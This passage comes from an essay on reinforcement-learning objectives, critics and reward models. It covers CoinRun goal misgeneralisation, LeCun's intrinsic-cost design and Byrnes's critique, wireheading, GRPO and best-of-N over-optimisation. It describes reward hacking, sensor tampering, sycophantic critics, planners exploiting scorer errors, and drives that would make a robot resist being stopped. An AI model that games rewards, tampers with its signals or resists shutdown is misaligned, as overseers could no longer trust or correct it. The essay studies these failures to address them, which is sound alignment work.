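| Different preference | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Some of each | 4 | 6 | 10 |

All three descriptions also give the same scores further from the wall, where discounting lowers the 10 by the same amount, and none of them gives any weight to the coin. More images would therefore not help tell the descriptions apart, because the critic outputs only the sum. The locked door's score of 4 has the same problem, since it could come from different combinations of prize and probability.

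Further training also would not settle whether the network's weights had stored a belief or a preference. If the agent repeatedly reached the wall and received no reward, training would change the weights and lower the critic's score in both cases.

Training compares the critic's scores with rewards, and its score for the wall is a wrong forecast of reward when the coin is somewhere else. "False belief" is therefore the more natural description for the critic. But this description depends on knowing how the network was trained, and it does not tell us what the agent as a whole pursues. After training, a PPO actor does not use the critic's output, so the agent would play the same if someone deleted the critic's final layer.

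We can also ask whether the actor falsely believes that walls have coins or simply prefers walls. One test would be to show an agent several walls without coins, leave its weights unchanged, and see whether it starts looking for coins instead. It might do so if it had a false belief, but not if it simply preferred walls. This test would not work on the CoinRun agent because it had no memory from one screen to the next.

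Langosco and colleagues define goals through behaviour. They test whether a model that pursues some reward explains an agent's path better than a simple device that reacts to the square in front of it. In a grid world, they constructed a path towards the place where a goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced it. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was about 0.07. The method can identify behaviour that looks directed at a wrong goal, but it doesn't distinguish a wrong preference from a wrong belief about where the reward is.

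### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Moving the coin in a few levels works if the designers know which substitute to rule out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that can find such levels automatically. An adversary chooses levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent's policy gets.

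Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce this mouse. But an adversary who picks only levels where the cheese is away from the corner can raise the average loss to as much as 1.

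The paper's two theorems generalise this example. The first shows that a policy can be nearly optimal on average in training and still pursue the substitute goal later, if the levels that expose that goal are rare enough. The second shows that a policy that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret can't do badly under any new mix of the same levels. It does not show that a real training method will find such a policy.

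Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with PPO agents in three grid worlds, varying the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary random sampling, the agents needed a share of about 10% to avoid the failure in two of the games, including a version of keys and chests, and about 1% in the third. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the game with cheese in a corner. The strongest method, which edited levels as well as selecting them and calculated the best possible return exactly, avoided the failure in every game at every share above zero.

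In most real tasks nobody can calculate the best possible return, so the agent has to estimate it. One estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved so far in a level. In keys and chests, this made the level-editing method worse than random sampling, probably because agents rarely earned high returns by chance when there were few chests. The paper suggests that a value network could help with the estimate, but an overconfident or misdirected critic might also mislead the adversary.

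The approach also needs levels that expose the problem and a correct reward in each of them. If the designers never created a level with a displaced coin, and the adversary couldn't create one either, even a perfect regret estimate would not reveal the problem. The results therefore support the view that varied training can rule out particular substitutes, but they do not guarantee that it rules out all of them.

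### The three tests without search

In all these agents, the critic fails the learning test and the error test for the same reasons as AlphaZero's value head. In DDPG, it partly passes the computation test, because while the critic stays fixed, more training moves the actor towards higher scores, including mistakenly high ones. In CoinRun, the actor moved away from the critic's highest score every time it went through the wall.

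The policy fails the error test and the computation test, as AlphaZero's did. The reward for the coin passes the learning test and the error test. It was 10 wherever the coin was, and both the actor and the critic were wrong by that standard. The computation test is harder to apply to the reward. More training on the same kind of level moved the agent towards more reward in similar levels, but did little to teach it to look for the coin elsewhere, which required training on different levels.

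If the agent had searched with the game's real rules, as AlphaZero does, it would probably have found any coin within range, even if the critic and the actor had learned the same mistakes.

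## LeCun's proposed architecture: a fixed cost module beside a trainable critic

In CoinRun, the reward function was part of the game, and the trained agent could not consult it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building the objective into the agent. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), describes a cost module with two parts. The first, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired to measure how bad a situation is, and would serve as the agent's fixed objective. The second is a trainable critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Whether this works depends on whether anyone can write a suitable intrinsic cost, and on how many of the agent's decisions it would determine.

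### How the agent would plan

LeCun's agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, so a low score is good. To choose an action, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module scores those states. All the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to any action would change the score. It uses this to improve the sequence, carries out the first action or the first few, and then plans again. DDPG follows a similar gradient through its critic, but only to train its actor, whereas LeCun's agent would do it every time it makes a decision.

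The intrinsic cost is a single number measuring the agent's immediate discomfort. LeCun suggests that it could be low when a legged robot stands up, when its battery is full or when people nearby are happy, and high near extreme heat or when the robot wields a dangerous tool. The agent trains the critic to predict intrinsic costs from the states that preceded them, using past states and costs retrieved from memory.

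A natural way to score a plan of T steps is to add up the intrinsic costs of the predicted states and let the critic stand in for everything afterwards:

$$\text{cost of plan} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} IC(s_t) + TC(s_T)$$

Here IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the trainable critic. MuZero's search scores a line of play the same way, except that MuZero has to learn its reward predictions, while IC is fixed.

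Suppose a robot with a low battery can plan three steps ahead. It can cross a hot corridor to its charger or stay in a cool room.

| Plan | Intrinsic cost of the next three steps | Critic's forecast after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the corridor | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stay in the room | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The robot crosses the corridor because the critic predicts a high future cost if it stays. If the critic had wrongly predicted 3 instead of 8, the robot would have stayed and run out of power. If the robot could plan ten steps ahead, its plan might include the empty battery, and the intrinsic cost module would then score it directly.

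Longer plans therefore leave less for the critic to estimate, but no agent can simulate the years of consequences that follow an important decision. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, an online post that compares human motivation with reinforcement learning, argues that people likewise seldom think a plan through to its actual rewards, and instead look a few steps ahead and judge the resulting situation.

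LeCun's description does not clearly separate the objective from the estimate. He defines the agent's total cost as the intrinsic cost plus the critic's output, and says that the agent should remain in states where the average total cost is low. Taken literally, this counts the critic's forecast on every step, the mistake that kept the agent at the means in the three-state problem. He also says that the ultimate goal is to minimise the intrinsic cost over the long run, which is the better reading.

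The architecture also includes a configurator, a module that prepares the rest of the system for each task. It can adjust the intrinsic cost to produce different behaviour at different times, and it can direct the critic towards a sub-goal. If the configurator learns, the agent's objective may change with what it has learned, even though the intrinsic cost module is hard-wired. Meta AI's summary of the proposal, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), lists how to train the critic and how to build the configurator as unsolved problems.

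### What LeCun has built since

Most of the later work concerns the world model. LeCun favors a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of every pixel. According to *VJEPA* (2026), planners of this kind look for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is close to a given goal in the model's representation space.

The usual distance in that space can mislead a planner. For example, a robot on the wrong side of a wall may be close to its goal in position but many steps away. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, trains the representation so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. This clearly improved planning on simple control tasks. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) learns a cost for whole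 predicted trajectories, partly from plans that failed when the agent carried them out.

In these planners, the agent minimises a learned estimate. The fixed part is the goal that the designer sets for each task, such as a position to reach. These planners show that learned costs can help an agent plan, but they don't test whether a permanent set of hard-wired drives would produce good behaviour. Other work follows the structure of the 2022 plan more closely. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites two papers from the same year, both co-authored by LeCun, on planning at several levels of abstraction.

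LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to develop world models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, LeCun describes planning as specifying a target state and searching for actions that lead to it. He also says that when a game program's value function gives an estimate that is too high or too low, the program has to correct the function from the result.

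AMI Labs says it wants its systems to be "controllable and safe", according to The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. LeCun himself is not worried about the worst outcomes, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In the 2022 design, however, safety depends on what someone writes into the intrinsic cost.

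### Why the intrinsic cost is hard to write

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, critiqued LeCun's proposal in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He agrees with much of the architecture but objects that LeCun says almost nothing about how to build the component that is supposed to make the agent kind and controllable.

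Some of the drives that LeCun lists could make the agent harder to control. A robot that dislikes an empty battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. One that dislikes pain has a reason to prevent people from hurting it, and a curious one may resist being kept on dull work. Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not be enough, because the agent may need curiosity to learn, and almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. People who feel hunger and pain can be good colleagues, but most people also have social drives that an AI would lack unless someone built them in.

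LeCun proposes social drives, such as enjoying praise and disliking human pain. Byrnes tries to work out what this would mean in practice. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is with people, whether they are happy, whether anyone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. Designers could then train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

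In a hypothetical from Byrnes, the robot straps people to beds and keeps them supplied with heroin, and they thank it deliriously. The scene would get top ratings for company, joy and praise, and a low rating for pain. Byrnes uses it to show that the ratings leave out most of what people care about, and that a capable planner would look for situations where the omission matters. He does not predict this particular outcome.

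Several commenters suggested better training targets for the module. One proposed predicting how a typical person would feel. Another proposed predicting how people today would judge a future if they had full information and nobody had manipulated them. Byrnes accepts that improving on LeCun's sketch is easy, but says nobody has a proposal that gives strong reason to expect a safe agent. He guesses that the corresponding part of the human brain would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and that nobody knows what those lines are.

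Byrnes compares the proposal to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that postpones the question of whether it will care about people. One could reply that a vision paper leaves every component vague, so the cost module deserves no special criticism. The comparison is strongest if the other components can succeed without the cost module, because researchers could then end up with a capable agent before they know how to give it a suitable objective.

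### A critic under pressure from the planner

Even if the intrinsic cost were perfect, the critic could still misjudge unfamiliar plans, because it learns from situations the agent has already been in. Byrnes points out that a capable agent will consider plans unlike anything in its past, including plans that use new technology. If the critic gives one of these plans far too low a cost, the planner is likely to find it, because it searches for low-cost plans.

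The risk grows with the amount of search. If the critic in the earlier example, which misjudges one plan in 1,000, rates that plan above any good one, a planner that considers more plans is more likely to find the bad plan and choose it.

| Plans considered | Chance of finding at least one such plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

The agent chooses well when it considers ten plans but almost certainly badly when it considers ten thousand. The intrinsic cost therefore fails the computation test, in a way that resembles MuZero's problem with the pit. Researchers have also measured this kind of over-optimisation in language models.

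Whether such an agent would be dangerous or merely useless depends on the critic's errors. If they were like random noise, a different plan might look best at each moment, and the agent's behaviour could become incoherent. But a stable error would give the agent a consistent reason to act, and it could then pursue a strange result quite competently.

A designer could add a penalty for unfamiliar plans. Byrnes thinks this idea may have merit, but the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning or inventing anything new. In a separate note, he says that if researchers could interpret the trained critic well enough, they could compare its valuations with what they want, and the intrinsic cost would not have to be perfect.

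### A fixed module with changing inputs

One of Byrnes's readers objected that the intrinsic cost would be computed from the agent's internal representation of the world, not from raw video. In LeCun's design, the perception module and world model produce that representation. Byrnes replied that this raises another difficulty, because the representations change as the agent learns, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay the same.

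For example, suppose one number in the representation, x, stands for the battery level, and the designers write the intrinsic cost as 10(1 − x). At a battery level of 0.9, the cost is 1. After more training, the world model stores the battery level elsewhere and uses x for the distance to the nearest door, which is 0.2. The same situation now has a cost of 8, although the formula hasn't changed. The objective fails the learning test because the agent's learning changed the score of the same state of the world.

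In a passage that Byrnes quotes, LeCun says he wants an immutable module to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". In this example, the drift enters through the module's inputs.

The commenter who later proposed a modified design gave two replies. Separate networks could translate the agent's internal states into text that people can read. The world model could also learn so slowly that the critic, the safety checks and the people in charge have time to adjust. The commenter suggested that the model's higher levels might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time. Slower learning would probably reduce the drift, but the agent would lose much of the ability to learn that motivated the design.

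The agent could also learn its utility function, like its critic. A learned function can adapt to new representations, and designers can correct it with new examples. But it changes with training, and a planner can exploit its errors as it exploits the critic's.

### The modified design

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's architecture to record how much of a plan's score usually comes from social drives and how much from practical ones, such as saving power. Practical drives should dominate when a robot reaches for a cupboard, and social drives when it plans a whole day. If a plan for the day depended unusually heavily on practical drives, or if the situation were entirely new, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure its actor.

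The controller would detect a robot that had begun to prioritize its battery over people. It would be less useful against the heroin plan, whose score comes almost entirely from the social drives, although the novelty of the situation might still trigger the controller.

The proposal also adds parts to the critic that would check whether a plan reflects good ethics, science and reasoning. The commenter does not claim that this guarantees safety, and accepts that the controller could fail, that the agent might tamper with it and that people disagree about ethics. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinion counted, he still would not know what code to write.

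### Maximising a signal or judging a future

A cost that depends on a sensor, such as a battery gauge, avoids the problem of changing representations because the gauge measures voltage the same way whatever the world model has learned. But the agent then has to predict the gauge's reading, and if its cost depends only on that reading, it has an incentive to tamper with the gauge.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent that maximises the reward signal it will receive with one that applies a utility function u to the states it predicts. If B stands for the agent's beliefs, s for the state that follows an action a, and r for the reward signal, the two agents score actions as follows:

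$$V^{\text{signal}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r, \qquad V^{u}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

Their example is a chess player that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games and loses the rest. If it instead tampered with its reward sensor, it would lose the game, but the sensor would report a win 95% of the time.

| Agent | Score for playing | Score for tampering | Choice |
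|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the signal | 0.2 | 0.9 | Tamper |
| Judges the predicted board | 0.2 | −1 | Play |

Both agents have the same beliefs, and both know that tampering loses the game. Manipulating a reward signal in this way is called wireheading. The agent that judges the board has no reason to do it, because its formula does not include the signal. It also would not want to replace u with an easier function, because it would judge that change by its present u.

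Both objectives can pass the three tests. "Receive as much signal as possible" does not change when the agent learns facts, the agent's forecasts of the signal can be wrong, and more computation helps it get more signal, possibly by acting on the sensor. The present utility function also passes if its inputs keep their meaning and the agent's predictions are accurate. The tests can therefore identify a fixed objective but cannot show whether it is the one the designers wanted.

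LeCun's intrinsic cost module scores predicted states, so his agent would judge futures over the length of a plan. But if the critic learns from recorded costs, it could learn from the module's errors. If a fault made the module output zero for an hour, the agent's memory would store those zeros, and the critic would learn to expect low costs in the states that led to the fault. The planner might then try to return to those states. Recalculating the costs of the stored states with a working module would avoid this.

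The weakness of a utility function is that somebody has to write it. Everitt and Hutter note that this is especially hard if the agent's internal states are opaque, as in a neural network. They build on Dewey's 2011 idea of value learning, in which an agent tries to satisfy a true utility function that it has to infer. The reward signal serves as evidence about that function, much as it does in de Font-Reaulx's theory of basic value.

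Treating reward as evidence is not enough. If the agent can choose its evidence, it can tamper with the sensor, receive a 1 and conclude that it has reached a good state. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent scores every action exactly as a signal maximiser does. They propose forbidding any action if the reward the agent expects to see differs from the reward it expects the resulting state to deserve. In the chess example, an agent that did not yet know which boards count as wins might give the tampered state a 50% chance of being a win. It would also expect the sensor to report 1 with 95% probability, and this mismatch would rule out tampering.

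The agent can still learn from rewards that it has not manipulated. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk, where seeing the milk is informative but the decision to look should not be. They leave open how to give an agent beliefs that match in all ordinary cases, where a mismatch would prevent the agent from taking harmless actions.

An agent can also predict its reward signal without pursuing it. Someone who knows that a phone game is very rewarding may delete it for that reason. The prediction is a reward model, which is knowledge about the signal. The person's goal, the outcome that shapes the plan, might be to finish some work. Turner's robot could likewise use its knowledge of the reward button to avoid the button.

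### The case for the critic as what the agent wants

*Human preferences as RL critic values* argues that human preferences may be a critic's estimates. When a light reliably comes on three seconds before a mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine system comes to respond to the light and stops responding to the food. If the light predicts food only half the time, the response to it is about half as strong. The post suggests that the same system attaches value to abstract ideas, so that a person who values freedom has a critic that responds strongly to the thought of it.

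If an AI worked like this, designers could easily change its goals through its critic. They could get the system to think about human flourishing and then raise the value the critic assigns to that thought. The post does not claim this would solve the whole problem, because someone would still have to choose the right thought, and the values might shift later.

*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* gives a similar account of the brain, drawing on Byrnes's work. One part of the brain learns and plans, and contains a critic that largely determines what a person wants. A separate part supplies the rewards that train this critic. On this theory, the reward system responds to some of our thoughts as well as to events, so imagining a friend's disapproval of something we did is unpleasant even when the friend will never find out about it. If the theory is right, the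 objective that trains a person and the values that guide the person's plans are in separate parts, as in LeCun's design.

The evidence is strongest for simple predictions in animals. Extending them to ideas like freedom is a hypothesis, as the post on human preferences says. The animal data are also complicated, because four food pellets produce a large dopamine response if four is the most the animal has had in the experiment, but a much smaller one if it has recently had ten. The post concludes that people do not maximise any single quantity.

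A commenter objected that heroin would excite the brain's reward system, yet most people do not want it, which the commenter took to show that the actor stores some of our values. The reply was that the critic also responds to the predicted life of an addict, and rates it very low. This is convincing as an account of people who have thought about the consequences and follow the critic's forecast over the immediate reward. The same explanation is less convincing for habits, which the post's author agrees can run without the critic.

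Another commenter doubted that a critic could value abstract ideas, since it could then reward itself just by thinking about them. The author answered that real consequences correct this. Someone who daydreams about meat all afternoon will be hungry in the evening, and someone who loses a job by arguing about freedom online may come to value the arguments, or even freedom, less.

That answer supports treating the critic as a description of what a person currently wants, but it also shows why the critic fails the learning test. The value the critic assigns to something falls when the person discovers that it leads to less reward than expected. Supporters of this view can accept that, because human wants change with experience. But they still need the reward, or something else outside the critic, to explain why the change is a correction.

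For an AI, such a correction can move the critic away from what its designers want. *What Values May an AI Learn?* imagines a chatbot whose critic learns from human ratings. Suppose the users are wrong about 5% of the questions and reward any answer they believe. A critic that values honesty then predicts the reward correctly 95% of the time, while one that values telling users what they already believe predicts it correctly every time, so training favors the second critic. The post suggests that designers might stop training the critic before this happens. The critic would then keep its preference for honesty but also its old beliefs, as with the frozen score for the locked door.

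## Language models trained by reinforcement: thinking longer without a critic

LeCun's agent would use its cost module and critic every time it planned. After training, most language models that reason at length have neither, only a policy that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models can still think longer by writing more before they answer, and this improves their answers on many problems. But nothing in the running system computes a reward, so it is harder to say what the extra thinking is for.

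### What training uses and what remains

For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. The reward usually arrives only after the last token. It comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known correct answer, or from a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences to score answers.

PPO trains a value model alongside the policy and uses it mainly as a baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that this value model is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and computation. The value model is also hard to train because it has to score every token when only the last one gets a reward. The paper introduces an alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model.

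| Component | PPO training | GRPO training | Normal use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value model | Yes | No | No |
| Reward model or answer checker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reference model (an earlier copy of the policy) | Yes | Yes | No |

In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer i, every token in that answer gets the advantage

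$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes training with groups of 16 answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Right answers out of 16 | Average reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
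| 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | none |

The group's average reward is a rough estimate of V for the question, and training discards it after the update. As the policy improves, the advantage of a right answer falls from 3.87 to 0.26, even though its reward stays at 1. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the policy learns nothing from a question when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

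Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly. If p is the policy's chance of answering a question correctly and the group is large, the average update raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of p, ignoring GRPO's other terms. This quantity increases with p, so the policy still learns to answer correctly.

DeepSeek's researchers also compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems and found that PPO did better when it relied less on its critic. PPO did nearly as well as GRPO at λ = 1, where the value model is only a baseline. It did considerably worse at the common setting of λ = 0.95, where most of the credit for a distant reward has to come through the value model's scores, as in CoinRun. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a plausible reason why those scores were poor. A model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts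 what it wrote earlier, so an unfinished answer is a weak guide to the final one.

Both methods also penalise the policy for moving too far from the reference model. During R1's training, the researchers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. This part of the training objective therefore changed as the model learned, while the reward for a right answer stayed the same.

### Longer reasoning from a policy alone

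DeepSeek's researchers trained a first version, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and for the required format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length late in training, both length and accuracy jumped. This suggests the model could make use of the extra length, although its weights were also changing.

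Longer reasoning earned more reward only because it more often led to the right answer, and training reinforced it. After training, the model receives no reward or advantage, but it still checks its work because its weights make such text likely. Turner described this situation, in which reward shapes a network that need not represent reward.

Developers of closed models disclose much less. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason and that more thinking time improved its results, but it did not publish the training algorithm. Google has said that the Deep Think mode of its Gemini models explores several ideas in parallel, but has not described in detail how the system chooses among them. Readers generally can't tell from public descriptions of the newest closed models whether training used a critic or whether a learned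 scorer helps pick the answer, so it isn't safe to assume that they all work like R1.

### Adding a value model back

A developer can add a scorer to a finished policy. For mathematics, this is usually a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Despite the name, some of these models estimate value. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares two process reward models. One was trained on another language model's judgements of each step. The other was trained on how often solutions continued from a step reached the right answer, so its score is a forecast.

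The difference matters when training adds up the scores. One version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised step scores that follow it. If the average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, each step that scores 0.9 contributes 2. The first token of a solution with two such steps therefore gets an advantage of 4, but if the same argument is spread over six such steps, the first token gets 12. If the scores are forecasts of the final answer, the sum counts the same forecast repeatedly, as in the three-state problem.

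Wang and colleagues instead use a value model only to choose between partial solutions. They trained it on 2.5 million pieces of reasoning about mathematics problems. Each piece ended in a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer within the length limit, and the value model learned to predict which. In a small version of their search, the policy extends each of two partial solutions in two different ways, by 4,096 tokens. The search keeps the two of these four that the value model scores highest, and repeats the process until the solutions are complete. A vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their scores, decides the answer.

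The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions. Majority voting simply takes the most common answer.

| Size of policy (parameters) | Solutions per problem | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

The value model predicts the success of the smallest of the three policies, because that policy completed all the solutions in the value model's training data. Its score can be too low for an approach that only a stronger policy could finish. This may be why the largest policy gained least, but that policy also had the smallest budget, so the results don't isolate the cause.

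*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) improves such scorers by combining information about steps and final answers. In a search that kept four partial solutions and tried twelve extensions of each, its scorer beat one that learned only from final answers by 4.9% on two sets of mathematics problems.

### When more selection makes answers worse

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. This can first help and then harm as N grows. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are right and score 0.8, 69% are wrong and score 0.3, and 1% are wrong but persuasive and score 0.95. The last column replaces the scorer with an exact checker.

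| Answers drawn | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance it is right | Chance with an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 73% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 88% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 37% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | Less than 0.01% | More than 99.9% |

With ten answers, the scorer mostly separates right answers from ordinary wrong ones. A set of a hundred usually includes a persuasive wrong answer, which the scorer picks. The score rises all the way down the table, so someone who watched only the score would not notice the decline in accuracy.

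The best-known measurements come from a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they selected harder for the smaller models' scores, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they fitted the large model's score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}},$$

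where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the policy's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Because d grows slowly, from about 1.2 at N = 10 to 2.4 at N = 1,000, a developer may have to draw very many answers before the decline appears.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar reversal in searches that score partial solutions. These searches did better than drawing complete solutions independently when there were few samples but worse when there were many, especially on hard problems and on problems unlike those in the scorer's training. A likely reason is that a search that wrongly discards a partial solution also loses every right answer that could have followed from it. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces the problem to the same kind of overestimation that affects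 DDPG's critic.

The decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favor the answers that selection tends to pick. As selection becomes stronger, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case where the shortfall from a better policy is at least about 0.17 times the scorer's typical error times $\sqrt{N}$, so drawing four times as many answers doubles this lower bound.

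Several remedies rely less on the single highest score. Wang and colleagues found that their weighted vote did much better than taking the top-scoring solution. In the invented example, the vote would pick the right answer because about 30 of the 100 answers are right, with a combined weight of 24, while the one persuasive wrong answer has a weight of 0.95. This assumes that the other wrong answers are scattered.

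Another remedy is to choose a candidate at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per choice. With one type of error in the predicted movements, the share of tasks completed safely rose modestly, from 48.7% to 53.0%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers and reports that results then kept improving as N grew. It also warns that too much caution rejects answers that are unusual because they are better. Byrnes had the same worry about penalising unfamiliar plans.

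DeepSeek's researchers met the same problem during training. They had found that a language model learns to exploit learned reward models in large-scale training, so they used none for reasoning tasks. They had no exact checker for helpfulness and safety, so they used reward models for those, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

### AlphaProof and exact checking

DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step. Most tasks lack such an exact checker. A network proposes steps and estimates value, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's looks for a complete proof. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean.

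If AlphaProof's value estimate is too high for a hopeless line, the search wastes time on it. But the checker will reject a wrong proof, however persuasive it is and however many attempts the program makes. The value estimate can still steer the search away from a proof that exists, as KataGo's steered its search away from the winning moves in positions with rings.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of each problem and trained on them before it found a proof. Its policy and value estimates changed as it worked, but the standard for a valid proof stayed the same. Of the systems that use language models, AlphaProof has the clearest fixed objective. Its weak point is translating problems into Lean, since Lean can confirm a proof of a statement that differs from the one people meant.

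### Whether the policy contains a value estimate

A model without a separate critic might still have one inside its policy. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues argue that a language model trained on preferences is implicitly a Q-function. The argument starts from an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, as SAC does. If τ is the weight of the bonus, the best policy satisfies

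$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}.$$

Every policy assigns probabilities to tokens, so we can invert the formula and treat those probabilities as evidence about Q. Adding a token a to a passage s always gives the same longer passage s′, so the reward for the token is $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reference policy, reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one.

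The policy's probabilities determine only the advantage, Q − V, not Q itself. Suppose τ = 0.1 and a model gives one token a probability of 73% and another 27%. The Q-values could be 0.95 and 0.85, in a problem the model has nearly solved, or 0.15 and 0.05, in one it will probably fail to solve. Adding a number Φ(s) to every Q-value in state s leaves the policy unchanged and adds Φ(s) − Φ(s′) to the reward, which is the reward shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell.

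Any policy that gives every token some chance also fits the formula for some reward. We can set V to zero everywhere and let the reward for each token be τ times the logarithm of its probability. The model is then "optimal" for a reward that merely describes what it does. The claim tells us something only when training ties the reward to an outside standard, as it does when a model learns from people's choices between answers. For two complete answers y to the same question x, the values along the way cancel, and the total reward is

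$$\sum_t r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + V(x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from it. V(x) is the same for both answers, so people's choices can teach the model which answer is better without teaching it how good either one is.

The model's hidden layers could still contain an estimate of value. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for one by training a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would eventually answer correctly. The probe learned by bootstrapping, as a critic does. The researchers then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it relied on least. It predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of them, and Xu and colleagues call the remaining units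 value neurons.

To test whether a seven-billion-parameter model uses these units, they set the top 1% in a single layer to zero and gave the model the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test. The table shows the results averaged over four layers.

| Units set to zero | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
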